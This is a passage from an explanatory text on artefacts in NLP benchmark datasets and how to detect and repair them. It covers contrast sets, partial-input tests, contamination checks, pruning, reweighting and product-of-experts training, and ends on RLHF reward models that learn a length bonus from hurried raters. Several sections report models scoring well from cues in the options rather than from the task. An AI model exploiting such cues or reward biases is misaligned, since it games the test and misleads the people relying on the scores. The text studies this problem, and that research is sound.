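Few datasets can be mirrored automatically, but experts can create a similar test by hand, called a contrast set. They edit each test item slightly, usually changing the correct answer but keeping most of the wording, and so most of the cues. A model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat its old answer.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. For NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence is true of two images, they changed "Two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs" to "Three similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs", or replaced one of the images. For IMDb film reviews, they rewrote a few phrases to make a negative review positive.

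They also define contrast consistency, which gives credit only if the model is right on the original item and every edited version. The table shows results, in per cent, for six of the datasets. The models differ between datasets, and the scores for Quoref and DROP are F1. People took the test on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Model, original test | Model, edited items | Model, whole set right | People, original items | People, edited items |
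|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| NLVR2 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – | – |
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |

On IMDb, the model lost 9.6 points and people lost 0.4, so greater difficulty does not explain the model's loss. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, so some of the model's 15.1-point loss may come from harder questions. The largest model loss was on DROP, but nobody measured human performance on the edited items. Some of those edits added reasoning steps, which could have made the questions harder for anyone.

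Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because the model has to get every item in a set right. If a model's errors on the original and edited IMDb reviews were unrelated, it would get both versions right 79% of the time (0.938 × 0.842), which is close to the 77.8% observed. Consistency scores are hard to compare between datasets because some have one edited item per set and others have several.

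Consistency is more revealing when it falls below chance. Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, on pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". In the first sentence, "with" belongs to "talks", and in the second to "demanded". Random guessing would get both sentences right 25% of the time. The parser got both right only 17.3% of the time, although it scored 95.7% on a standard test. It seems to have linked "with" to whichever word it usually belongs to, regardless of what came after.

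Most edits took one to three minutes, so 200 would take about three to ten hours. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset designers to write the edits themselves before release, without consulting a model, because seeing a model's answers would steer the edits towards that model's weaknesses. They also warn that although a contrast set can show that a model gets the task wrong, a good score cannot prove that it has mastered the task, since nobody can write every possible edit.

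### Evidence that models can ignore the cues

Srikanth and Rudinger used the same kind of editing on SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, she is riding it through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment.

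They then tested a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows its percentage accuracy for each change of label, with 50 pairs per cell.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa's average is 73%. A model that considered only the hypothesis would mostly keep the original label and score close to zero, so RoBERTa clearly used the premise. On 300 items from a related task, where an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, it scored about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a partial-input baseline shows only that a model might ignore the context, not that it does.

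The 42% is an exception to their summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Writers of neutral hypotheses often added a detail that the premise left open, and RoBERTa may have still treated such details as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them. RoBERTa scored 91% on ordinary SNLI items, about 18 points higher than on the edited ones. Gardner and colleagues treat losses of this size as evidence that models have not mastered a task. Both interpretations can be right if RoBERTa uses the premise and the cues together.

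How much a model relies on the cues also depends on the dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* describes a test that requires no editing. The researchers replaced the premise with one from another random pair, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often a model abandoned an earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on RTE, which has only two labels, changed their answer at least 97% of the time. Those trained on MultiNLI did so 47% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, so they often kept their answer even though the new premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis.

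A high partial-input score predicted these results poorly. Partial-input models did very well on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, but full-input models trained on it changed their answer at least 97% of the time. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the premise as the prompt included more solved examples. On MultiNLI, it changed its answer in 92.9% of cases without examples and 62.0% with three examples of each label, while its ordinary accuracy rose.

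Designers should check some of the swapped pairs by hand before using this test. The researchers checked 50 pairs from SNLI and found that "neutral" was correct for only 70% of them, because many captions describe similar people, so they excluded the dataset. A model that relies on shared words can also pass the test, because unrelated sentences have few words in common.

### Whether cues change the ranking of language models

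Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, asked whether some language models rank highly on multiple-choice benchmarks because they are better at using cues in the options. To test this, they built a contrast set from existing questions. They used software to find pairs of questions in which the correct answer to each closely resembled a wrong option for the other. They then gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one correct each time, so a model that ignored the question could do no better than guess.

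The contrast set has 820 questions from six common-sense datasets. Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 language models on the original questions and on the contrast set, with the question always visible. They compared the models' rankings on the two sets using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. τ was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Without ties, a τ of 0.88 means that only four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

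They conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to cues in the options. This result is good evidence that the ranking was fair to these models, but weaker evidence that the models did not use the cues. If all 12 gained about equally from the cues, every score would be too high but the ranking would stay the same. We cannot tell from the scores whether this happened, because the contrast questions have two options and the originals have up to eight.

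*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* reports that large reasoning models seem to benefit from seeing the options. A simple check is to compare a model's score on the question and options together with its score on the options alone. Balepur and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models and found that GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well on SuperGPQA without the question as with it when they answered directly, so cues in the options could account for much of their scores. The question made a noticeably larger difference when these models reasoned first. Balepur and colleagues suggest testing models with and without the question, with reasoning switched on, as one way to check that a full score does not come only from the options.

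### Removing words that a reader needs

Another test is to remove information from the input and measure how much of its performance a model keeps. Earlier experiments found that models trained on MultiNLI keep much of their accuracy when all the nouns are removed, although people find many of the resulting items difficult or impossible to label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, 2026) repeated these experiments with eight large language models and investigated why the models still do well.

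Models may do well on items with words removed because the original items were in their training data (contamination), or because the remaining words contain cues. Contamination should improve results on altered items whose text appeared in the training data. Cues should improve results on items that can be solved from the hypothesis alone, and this advantage should disappear when the cue words are also removed.

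The researchers measured the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

R = 100 × (s_pert − c)/(s_clean − c) is the percentage of a model's above-chance score that remains when the items are altered. s_pert is the score on altered items, s_clean is the score on intact items, and c is the score expected from guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. With c at 33.3%, R is 100 × 39.5/54.5, or about 72%.

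Altered text also makes language models favour one answer, which can hide their remaining ability to tell the answers apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI items with the nouns removed, compared with 52% of intact ones. Where possible, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest-scoring answer. The correction raised DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

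The next table compares MultiNLI with Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. The Adversarial NLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| Model | MultiNLI, intact (%) | MultiNLI, R without nouns (%) | Adversarial NLI, intact (%) | Adversarial NLI, R without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
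| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

All the models that answer directly retained more on MultiNLI (36% to 72%) than on Adversarial NLI (14% to 29%). Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, retained almost as much on Adversarial NLI as on MultiNLI. That result comes from one model on 400 items per task, without the correction for favoured answers, so it is too early to say that reasoning removes the difference.

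### Checking for contamination

In the first of three tests for contamination, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. Qwen seemed to do this well, but it could copy some words from the item's other sentence. When they excluded those words, Qwen restored 29% of the rest in MultiNLI and between 27% and 34% in the rounds of Adversarial NLI, so this test didn't suggest that either dataset was more contaminated than the other.

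The second check measured the probability a model assigned to the rarest words in each item. OLMo 3 32B gave these words the highest probabilities in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, a possible sign of familiarity, but Qwen did not show the same pattern.

For the third, they searched OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences from the items. They found the premises of about 72% of the items in the first round of Adversarial NLI and 71% in the second, compared with 21% in MultiNLI. Those two rounds use Wikipedia passages, which OLMo had seen as ordinary text. Long hypotheses almost never appeared in the training data, so there was little sign that it included the benchmarks themselves. If familiar text made models more robust, the models should have retained more on Adversarial NLI, but they retained less.

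Within a dataset, familiar premises did not help either. Of 80 comparisons between items whose premises appeared in the training data and items whose premises did not, seven showed a statistically reliable difference, some in each direction. Chance alone would produce about four. However, the search could detect only exact copies and used training data from an earlier version of OLMo.

### What happens when the cue words go

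To test the other explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a hypothesis-only classifier to divide MultiNLI into easy and hard items. When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones, OLMo 3 7B 4.0 points less, and Qwen 2.0 points less. When they kept only nouns and verbs, these three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. This removes function words (grammatical words such as "not" and "some"), which are among the strongest cues in MultiNLI.

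The other models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when the nouns were missing, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. DeepSeek lost less on easy items only when the premise was missing altogether, and the results for Muse Glimmer were mixed. The researchers could use the hosted models only through a provider and did not know what data they were trained on, so they could not rule out that these models had memorised MultiNLI.

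They therefore built 368 items that no model could have seen, mostly with premises from Wikipedia pages newer than 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for 168 items using MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and for another 148 using instructions to avoid the known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from different versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended ones.

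The table shows the share of above-chance performance that each model retained, in per cent.

| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
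| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed from the items, all eight models retained more on the MultiNLI-style items. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested retained less on them. Contamination cannot explain this, since the items were new. The hosted models and Grok also showed this pattern, which they had not clearly shown on MultiNLI, so they can use the same cues.

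Some of the differences are small, such as DeepSeek's 53% versus 49%. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. Most items had only one volunteer's label, and the researchers advise caution about the exact figures.

A model can also cope with missing information because it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six language models on the yes/no questions in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. The five models they also compared on MultiNLI kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance AUC on BioASQ without the evidence, but only between 26% and 51% on MultiNLI without the premise. A classifier that saw only the wording of the BioASQ questions did no better than the majority baseline on recent tests, so the models were probably using biomedical knowledge rather than cues in the wording.

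### Why the benchmark cannot tell the two solutions apart

The eight models labelled 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free items correctly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as evidence that the models can draw the inference when no cue is available. These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the selection removed items on which the volunteers disagreed with the intended label. The two language models that wrote the hypotheses may also have left cues of their own, which a classifier trained on MultiNLI would not detect. Editing the premises, as in a contrast set, would be a stricter test.

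A model can label a MultiNLI pair correctly by comparing the two sentences or by relying on a cue word, and it gets the same score either way. Removing the nouns shows that models can fall back on cue words when they have little else to use, but not which method they use on the intact pair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore argue that a high MultiNLI score does not show whether a model understands the sentences. They recommend publishing a hypothesis-only analysis alongside any claim that a model performs well on altered input and, where possible, repeating the test on items newer than the model's training data.

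## Repairing the data or the training

Deleting the contradictions that contain "no" stops the word from giving away that label, but Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that this creates a new artefact, because "no" then becomes a sign of the other two labels. The table illustrates this with invented counts for 1,000 hypotheses that contain "no".

| What the designer does | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Accuracy of the best guess from "no" alone |
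|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 90 | 850 | 85% |
| Deletes the contradictions | 60 | 90 | 0 | 60% |
| Deletes items until the labels are equal | 60 | 60 | 60 | 33% |
| Adds items until the labels are equal | 850 | 850 | 850 | 33% |

Once the contradictions are gone, a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. It would then misclassify the hypothesis "There is no dog" whenever the premise mentions a dog. Equal counts across the labels remove the cue, but achieving them by deletion discards 820 of the 1,000 hypotheses, and achieving them by addition requires writing 1,550 new ones.

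Because easy items also teach real inferences, Gururangan and colleagues recommended balancing artefacts across the labels instead of eliminating them.

Developers can also change the training instead of the data, so that a model learns less from items with a cue. This may improve the model, but as Namjoo and colleagues point out, it does not repair the test.

### Pairing an item with one that reverses the answer

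Goyal and colleagues balanced VQA one question at a time, so that the same question would have different answers for different pictures. Making all answers equally common across the dataset would not have been enough, because a model could still learn that questions beginning "Is there a clock" nearly always have the answer "yes".

After a worker found a similar picture that seemed to change the answer to a question, ten others answered the question for the new picture. The second version of VQA has about 1.1 million question-picture pairs, almost twice as many as the first.

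The balance is incomplete because only about 70% of questions have two different answers. Another 22% had no suitable picture, and for roughly 9% the most common answer stayed the same with the new picture.

The researchers tested one model that saw only the question and several that also saw the picture. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the question-only model and the best model that also saw the picture.

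| Training data | Test data | Question only | Question and picture | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2 | 60.4 | 12.2 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4 | 54.2 | 12.8 |
| Balanced, same size as the original | Balanced | 41.5 | 56.1 | 14.6 |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0 | 59.1 | 16.1 |

Replacing the training data with a balanced set of the same size added 1.9 points for the model given the picture and almost nothing for the model without it. This is good evidence that balancing made the model use the picture more.

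The question-only model's 43.0% is less alarming than it looks. If the answer to a question is "yes" for one picture and "no" for the other, a model that always answers "yes" is still right half the time.

Text is easier to balance than photographs because people can edit it. A counterfactual edit changes an item just enough to change its label. For example, an annotator might turn "The plot was dull and I left early" into "The plot was gripping and I stayed to the end". Words such as "plot" then occur once with each label, so they no longer predict the label. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaushik and colleagues as an example of such edits. The method resembles contrast sets, but designers can also use it for training data.

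Counterfactual edits have two limits. "Dull" and "gripping" still predict the label, and if many annotators choose the same replacements, those words may become new artefacts. Someone must also check the label of every edited item, whereas deleting items leaves only ones that people have already checked.

### Replacing wrong answers that are too easy

In a multiple-choice dataset, designers can keep the question and the right answer and replace only the wrong answers. SWAG and HellaSwag do this with adversarial filtering, which replaces the machine-written answers that classifiers reject most easily. Every question stays, so the dataset covers the same topics as before.

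BERT's success on SWAG suggested that the new wrong answers may be hard only for the classifiers used as filters. Schwartz and Stanovsky compare the first published scores on several filtered datasets with the best scores a year or two later. Accuracy rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, whose designers had removed predictable items.

Better scores do not prove that the later models used cues, because those models may also have been better at the task. The evidence is more direct for HellaSwag, where Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options alone and it reached 87%.

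Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which dataset designers filter more aggressively and developers build models that find subtler cues. They argue that filtering taken to its limit would leave a model nothing to learn from, as would balancing every combination of words.

### Removing the items that classifiers predict best

AFLite, the filtering method behind WinoGrande, removes whole items. It works in rounds:

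1. A pretrained model converts each item into a list of numbers, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Many simple classifiers each train on a different random half of the items and predict the labels of the other half.
3. Each item receives a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. The designers remove the items with the highest scores and start the next round with the rest.

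The rounds end when the dataset reaches a minimum size or no remaining item is predictable enough to remove. Namjoo and colleagues adapted the method to TruthfulQA's pairs of true and false answers, using 64 classifiers and removing ten pairs per round. If 32 of the classifiers did not train on an answer and 28 of those label it correctly, its predictability is 28/32, or 0.875. A pair's score is the average predictability of its two answers.

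AFLite does not require anyone to know what the cue is. But it cannot distinguish an item with a cue from one that is easy for a good reason.

Removing items also affects a score regardless of which items are removed, because a smaller test gives a noisier result and a smaller training set usually makes a model worse. Researchers therefore compare a pruned dataset with randomly pruned datasets of the same size. If both give the same result, the choice of items made no difference.

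### Audit-Prune on TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues' own method, Audit-Prune, targets known cues. It uses the weights from their six-feature classifier to score how strongly each pair of answers supports the pattern:

b = the sum of |weight of the feature| × |difference between the two answers|

The difference is in standard deviations, and the sum includes only features where the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset. Suppose negation has a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.2, and true answers in the dataset tend to have more negations and to be longer than false ones. In one pair, the true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than the false one but is 0.5 standard deviations shorter. Only negation counts towards the score, so b is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

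The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at or below a target of 0.53. It then tries returning each removed pair and keeps those that do not push the AUC above the target. For TruthfulQA, it removed 403 of the 790 pairs and returned 89, which left 476.

Refitting after every removal matters. When the researchers scored all the pairs once and removed them in that order, they could not get the AUC below 0.58.

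On the 476 remaining pairs, the classifier's AUC is 0.528, compared with 0.715 on the full set. A random selection of 476 pairs also gives 0.715, so the reduction comes from the choice of pairs. AFLite leaves an AUC of 0.603 at the same size, but the comparison favours Audit-Prune because the six features used to measure the result also guided the removal. The program was also working towards the AUC of 0.528, so reaching it is weak evidence that other cues have gone.

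A separate experiment tests this better. The researchers used a language model to write 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedging and length typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. They trained nine classifiers, each based on a different pretrained model, to recognise true answers in TruthfulQA. Each was trained once with all the pairs and once with only the 476.

Training on the cleaned set significantly improved results on the new pairs for five of the nine classifiers. The one based on SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, rose from 42.7% to 63.4%, and the one based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. On another 131 pairs written without attention to style, results didn't change significantly for any of the nine.

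A weak version of the old pattern remained in the cleaned set. Even after training on the cleaned data, a classifier that used only the six features labelled none of the 131 reversed pairs correctly.

Namjoo and colleagues also checked whether cleaning changed the ranking of 14 models. The correlation between the rankings on the full and cleaned sets was 0.915, where 1 means identical rankings. For random sets of 476 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.961, but 8% of those sets had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. Most of the change could therefore come from having fewer questions.

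### Pruning a video benchmark

Brown and colleagues pruned VSI-Bench, the benchmark of spatial questions about videos, in two ways. The first used handwritten filters for each type of question. One filter removed questions about objects close to the average size of their category, because a model can answer those without the video. Together, the filters removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions, or 54%.

The researchers then tested a video model that they had trained on similar questions, with the video and without it.

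| Questions | Score with video | Score without video | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| 2,362 left by the filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Random selection of the same size | – | – | 12.4 |

The filters were meant to remove questions that a model can answer without the video, which partly explains the lower score without it. The wider difference is more informative, because removing questions at random left it at 12.4 points on average over ten attempts, so the change depends on which questions were removed.

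The second way, iterative bias pruning, follows AFLite's loop. A classifier without access to the video scores each question, the program removes a batch of the easiest ones, and a newly trained classifier scores the rest. Pruning stops when the program has removed a set number of questions or no remaining score is above a threshold.

When this program removed 54% of each type of question, scores with and without video differed by 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 for random removal. When it removed as many questions of each type as the hand-written filters had, the difference was 14.5 points in one run and 14.7 in another.

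The hand-written filters had a larger effect, 16.7 points, but some of it may come from a change in the mix of questions. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. The program removed an equal share of each question type, so a change in the mix cannot explain its 14.1-point effect.

Brown and colleagues found several limits to pruning:

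- The hand-filtered set widened the difference by more than four points for only two of seven models. These were the two with the highest scores without video. For four of the others, the change was one point or less in either direction.
- On MMMU, where the audit had found few regularities to learn, removing 100 questions changed the difference from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Random removal gave anything from 4.6 to 8.8.
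- The choice of classifier matters. When a language model and a simpler classifier with hand-made features each chose 200 questions to remove, their choices hardly overlapped.
- Training on similar questions still raised the score without video by 11.7 points on the hand-filtered set, so it still contains regularities that a model can learn. The researchers did not repeat their full audit on it.

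For these reasons, they released the smaller set as a separate benchmark, and recommend a new audit before anyone releases a refined version.

### What pruning cannot restore

Pruning further reduces coverage of topics that already had few questions. TruthfulQA-476 keeps 78 of the 100 questions in the general category of misconceptions, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics. One question is too few to draw conclusions about a model's political misconceptions. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, which fits the pattern that Audit-Prune targets.

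Deleting common items from a dataset raises the share of rare ones but not their number. If 100 of 10,000 items are rare, deleting 5,400 common items raises the rare share from 1% to about 2.2%. There are still only 100 rare items, so a score on them is no more precise than before, and a model has no more of them to learn from. If nobody wrote a particular case, someone has to write new items to include it.

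### Removing and reweighting training items

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested in *HypoNLI* whether removing items from the SNLI and MultiNLI training sets produces a better model. They searched the hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occurred in at least 50 training items and were closely tied to one label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions.

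The researchers removed every item that contained a pattern above a chosen threshold and retrained three models. As a control, they removed the same number of items at random. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one of these models, ESIM. Every pattern in the hypothesis points to a wrong label in the "misleading" items and to the right label in the "helpful" ones.

| Training items removed from SNLI | Share kept | All test items | Helpful patterns | Misleading patterns |
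|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| Items with a pattern above 80% | 67.4% | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| Random, same number | 67.4% | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 |
| Items with a pattern above 50% | 4.0% | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| Random, same number | 4.0% | 76.8 | 94.6 | 48.9 |

Removing the strongest patterns improved accuracy on misleading items by 2.7 points over training on all the data. The other two models gained at most 1.0 and 2.6 points on SNLI. Strict removal was better than random removal on these items but much worse than training on all the data, because it left only 4% of the data.

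Reweighting keeps all the items but lets some of them influence the model more than others. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, gave each item this weight:

w = 1 / P(label | hypothesis)

P(label | hypothesis) is the probability that a hypothesis-only classifier gives to the item's label. The invented counts for "no" show why this weighting works. If the classifier has learned only how often each label occurs with the word, each of the 850 contradictions has a weight of 1/0.85, so together they count as 1,000 items. The 60 entailed hypotheses have a weight of 1/0.06 each and the 90 neutral ones 1/0.09, so each of these groups also counts as 1,000. The weighting balances the word across the three labels without deleting or adding any items.

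The price is that each of the 60 entailed hypotheses counts as much as about 14 contradictions. Any wrong label among them does correspondingly more damage, and small errors in the classifier's probabilities lead to large errors in the weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version:

w = 1 / ((1 − ε) × P(label | hypothesis) + ε)

A larger ε makes the weights more equal. For a probability of 0.05, the weight is 20 without smoothing, 14.5 with an ε of 0.02 and 6.9 with an ε of 0.1.

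The table shows the accuracy of DIIN, a model that sees both sentences, after training on MultiNLI.

| Test set | Ordinary training (%) | Strong reweighting, ε = 0.02 (%) | Weaker reweighting, ε = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, same genres | 76.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| SNLI | 68.5 | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| SICK | 56.7 | 57.2 | 58.4 |
| JOCI | 41.2 | 48.6 | 48.8 |

Reweighting raised accuracy on JOCI by more than seven points and lowered it on MultiNLI by 4.7 to 9.5 points. Both results make sense if the model relied less on the cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI does worse than chance on JOCI, so the cues are misleading there. They are useful on MultiNLI's own test set and on SNLI, so a model that ignores them loses some correct answers there.

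Part of the loss may still be real harm to the model. On the MultiNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, the model's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 62.2% with strong reweighting and hardly changed with weaker reweighting. The weaker version left more of the cue in the data but was also better on all four test sets, so for this model, removing the cue almost completely did more harm than good.

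The benefit also depends on the training set. After training on SNLI, the largest improvement on JOCI was 2.2 points, with a loss of 3.4 points on SNLI.

### Product of experts

Product-of-experts training also discounts easy items, but the discount depends on what the main model has learned so far. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer applied the method to known dataset biases in 2019. Developers first train a bias-only model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. While they train the main model on the full input, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

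p(label) = p_bias(label) × p_main(label) / the sum of these products over all labels

Suppose the hypothesis contains "not" and the pair is a contradiction. The bias-only model already assigns "contradiction" a high probability, but the main model does not yet.

| Label | Bias-only model | Main model | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (right) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.92 |
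| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Entailment | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right label. For the main model alone, the loss would be −ln 0.40, or 0.92. For the combination, it is −ln 0.92, or 0.08. Training raises the main model's score for the right label in proportion to 1 minus the probability of that label. This falls from 0.60 to 0.08 in the combination, so the main model learns little from this item.

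Now suppose that the right label is entailment. The bias-only model's probabilities are unchanged, but the main model gives 0.40 to entailment and 0.30 to each of the other labels. The combined probability of entailment is 0.07, the loss is 2.72, and the push is 0.93. The main model learns most from items on which the cue is misleading. After training, developers discard the bias-only model and keep the main one.

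The method discounts only what the bias-only model can detect. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot help against the shared-word rules that HANS tests. A bias-only model also cannot distinguish a cue from real knowledge, so the main model may learn less from some good items.

The evidence from a recent replication, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), is weak. Mathew trained a small version of the language model ELECTRA on SNLI. Product-of-experts training reduced the model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.0%. Accuracy on SNLI's test set was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% under ordinary training.

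That is a small cost in accuracy, but several problems make the result hard to interpret:

- Despite the title, the training does not multiply probabilities. It gives each item a weight that falls as the hypothesis-only model's confidence rises, whether or not that model is right. Items with a misleading cue therefore count less, whereas true product-of-experts training would make them count more.
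- The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. Both are well below the 67% to 72% that other researchers found on SNLI, so the model may have missed many of the cues.
- A model that was always right would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is right. If the lower figure is correct, agreement of 45.0% is about what an accurate model should show, and 49.85% was not far above it.
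- The main comparison uses SNLI's own test set, and the other tests are small ones built for the study. On 150 SNLI items with negation and many shared words, accuracy was 82.7% instead of 78.9%, a difference of about six items.

Mathew also found that the model still struggled with numbers, double negation and sentences whose meaning depends on how their parts combine. Zhang's results on JOCI are better evidence that discounting cues can help on other data, although they come from a different method and an older model.

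### Repair, recollect or retire

Repair makes sense when the designer knows the cue and enough good items would remain without it. Adding items that reverse the answer is usually better than deletion, since it keeps the existing cases. If there is no money for new items, pruning is reasonable for a test, provided the designer compares it with random removal, publishes how many items remain in each category and audits the result with a different kind of classifier. For training data, mild reweighting is a sensible first attempt. The designer should judge its success on data collected in another way, because a model can score well on the original test by using the cue.

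When a fault comes from how the data was produced, it is better to collect part of the data again. In VSI-Bench, dishwashers average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can guess the size without visual input. Radiator sizes vary far more. Brown and colleagues suggest choosing objects so that sizes vary within each category, which would keep the question type and remove the cue. New items are also the only remedy for missing cases, such as an untested kind of negation or a category that pruning has nearly emptied. Designers can often collect new items for those gaps alone.

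A repaired test should be retired if a new probe can still answer most of it without the essential input. GoldenSwag, the filtered version of HellaSwag, is a candidate because Chandak's trained model reached 93% on it. A test should also be retired if pruning would leave too few items to separate the models being compared. A retired test can still be useful for training, as the freely written hypotheses in Bowman's trial were despite their artefacts.

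## Auditing the preference judgements used to train assistants

Developers train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices are used to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and the developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher.

Raters who only choose between answers can still introduce a pattern that has little to do with quality. Checking the facts in a long answer may take several minutes, while its length, lists and confident tone are visible at a glance. An answer that agrees with the user also gives the rater less reason to look for mistakes. A rater who is short of time may therefore satisfice, as some question writers do, and judge answers by what is easy to see.

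### How choices become a reward

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores so that the raters' recorded choices become as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, and it follows from the share of raters who choose A:

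r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers of different lengths and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The formula doesn't limit the bonus. If the answers in these pairs differed by about 100 words and the reward model extrapolates linearly, an answer 500 words longer gets a bonus of about 2.0. The model would give it an 88% chance of winning, although no rater saw such a pair.

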